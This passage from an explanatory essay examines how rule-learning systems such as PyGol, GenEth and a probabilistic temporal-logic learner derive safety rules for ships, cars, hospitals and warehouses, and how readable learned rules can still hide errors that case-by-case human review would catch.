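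Numbers cause the same problem. At sea, a ship is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line pointing straight out from the other ship's side. Treloar and colleagues divided the directions around a ship into 32 sectors, numbered clockwise from the bow, so that overtaking covers sectors 10 to 22. They gave PyGol positive examples in sectors 12 and 22 and negative ones in sectors 9 and 23. A fifth example involved no risk of collision. PyGol learned that overtaking covers only sectors 12 to 22, which leaves out sectors 10 and 11.

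Suppose an autonomous ship uses the learned rule and approaches another ship from sector 11. The law counts this as overtaking and requires the autonomous ship to keep clear, so the other ship's crew hold their course. The learned rule does not count it as overtaking, and the researchers' other rules treat it as a crossing. The autonomous ship has the other ship on its port side, so it also holds its course, and the ships may collide.

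Treloar and colleagues spotted the wrong boundary because they had already written the correct rule by hand. They expected more examples to fix the boundary. If nobody had written the rule down, reviewers would have no correct version to compare with the learned one.

### Rare disasters and missing predicates

A learner will see few examples of a rare disaster, just as it will see few examples of a rare allergy. A hospital will probably also change its procedures after each death, which prevents further examples of the same kind.

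Methods that tolerate errors can also mistake a rare danger for noise. At the end of learning, Wang and colleagues delete any rule that covers fewer than a fifth as many dangerous examples as the rule that covers the most. If the top rule covers 100 accidents, a rule that covers 19 is deleted. They prove that the remaining rules never raise a false alarm on the safe examples kept for training, but after the deletion they can no longer guarantee that the rules catch every dangerous example. This choice might be justified for a warning system that pilots would learn to ignore if it raised too many false alarms, but a hospital would usually want a guarantee that the rules catch every dangerous case.

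The safe examples can also be unreliable, because routine traffic counts as safe if nothing went wrong. A reckless manoeuvre that ended well can therefore be labelled safe, and the learner then has to avoid any rule that would forbid it.

When disasters are missing from the examples, people can fill some of the gaps by inventing cases, as Wang and colleagues did for ten of their 38 test scenarios. But neither the invented cases nor hand-written constraints will include a danger that nobody has imagined.

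People also still choose the predicates. None of those in *World2Rules* describes speed, distance or visibility, so the rules cannot distinguish two situations that differ only in fog. The rules for ships depend on a predicate risk_collision(X, Y), which Treloar and colleagues entered by hand for each example and left for future work to define. They report that the 1972 convention that drew up the regulations rejected a proposal to measure this risk only by how close the ships would come. PyGol thus learned the angle at which overtaking begins, which the law already states, but did not learn the much harder concept of when ships risk colliding. Similarly, someone has to score how much harm an action does before GenEth starts learning.

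The logic can be too weak to express a specification even when the predicates are right. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022) used states labelled safe or unsafe to learn formulas about what a system can achieve within a few steps. Their formulas can join conditions with "and" but not with "or". In one experiment, a simulated warehouse counted as safe if two containers of rubidium touched or two containers of water touched. With eight safe examples and at least four unsafe ones, no formula fitted. With four safe examples and no unsafe ones, the program sometimes learned little more than that one container stands on another.

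### What people can see in a readable rule

The case for this approach is that people judge particular situations better than they write definitions, and that they can read and correct the rules the learner derives from their judgments. The results from GenEth give some support to the first claim. The pharmacist example illustrates the second, since she could repair the rule that endangers Gus by replacing one predicate. However, several of these studies contain readable rules with mistakes that are easy to overlook.

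Treloar and colleagues' published program includes these two hand-written rules:

```
applies(X, Y, rule16_giveway) ← applies(X, Y, rule14_crossing)
applies(X, Y, rule17_standon) ← applies(X, Y, rule13_overtaking), aft(Y, X)
```

Rule 14 of the regulations covers ships that meet head-on, and it is named rule14_headon in the rest of the program. Nothing defines rule14_crossing, so the program never requires two ships that meet head-on to give way. In the other rule, X is the overtaking ship and aft(Y, X) means X is behind Y. As printed, this rule makes the overtaking ship hold its course, although the law requires it to keep clear.

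One of the rules that Veronese and colleagues learned is harder to read correctly. With clearer names, it is:

move_slow(D) ← goal(D, G), G > 2, distance(P), not pedestrian(D, P)

The rule seems to mean that the car drives slowly towards a distant goal if no pedestrian is in that direction. But P can be any distance, so one distance without a pedestrian is enough to satisfy its condition. If somebody stands one cell ahead and nobody stands two cells ahead, the car still drives on. The researchers discuss a possible danger in another rule but not in this one.

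Rens and colleagues also tested whether their program could recover a formula they had chosen, which was meant to keep rubidium away from water because rubidium explodes on contact with it. The formula requires that, with high probability, the warehouse can soon contain some stack with rubidium above water and a separator between them. The program recovered the formula every time, even from four safe examples and no unsafe ones. But the formula itself was wrong, because a warehouse with one such stack satisfies it even if another container of rubidium stands directly on water.

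Anyone who tested two ships head-on, a pedestrian one cell ahead, or rubidium on water would notice the corresponding mistake. The right case would also reveal a mistake in GenEth's driving principle. Under one of its conditions, an action is preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and under another, if it does better at preventing harm. Suppose a driver has not noticed a person ahead, and the next lane is clear. Under the principle, taking control and swerving is preferable to leaving the driver alone because it prevents harm, but leaving the driver alone is also preferable to swerving because it keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted driving system might do.

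Reviewers should therefore read each rule and also judge what it does in new cases, as the designer did with the file-sharing rules. This makes better use of people's ability to judge cases, but a person or program must still produce a case like Gus.

Designers can limit the damage from bad learned rules by treating prohibitions and exceptions differently. If the hand-written allergy constraint stays in force and learned rules can only forbid more, a bad rule may delay a harmless dose but cannot permit one that the constraint forbids. Exceptions lift prohibitions, as with the exemption for desensitised patients or the privilege of a ship limited by its draught. A learned exception should take effect only after a specialist has looked for a patient or ship for which it fails and has approved it.
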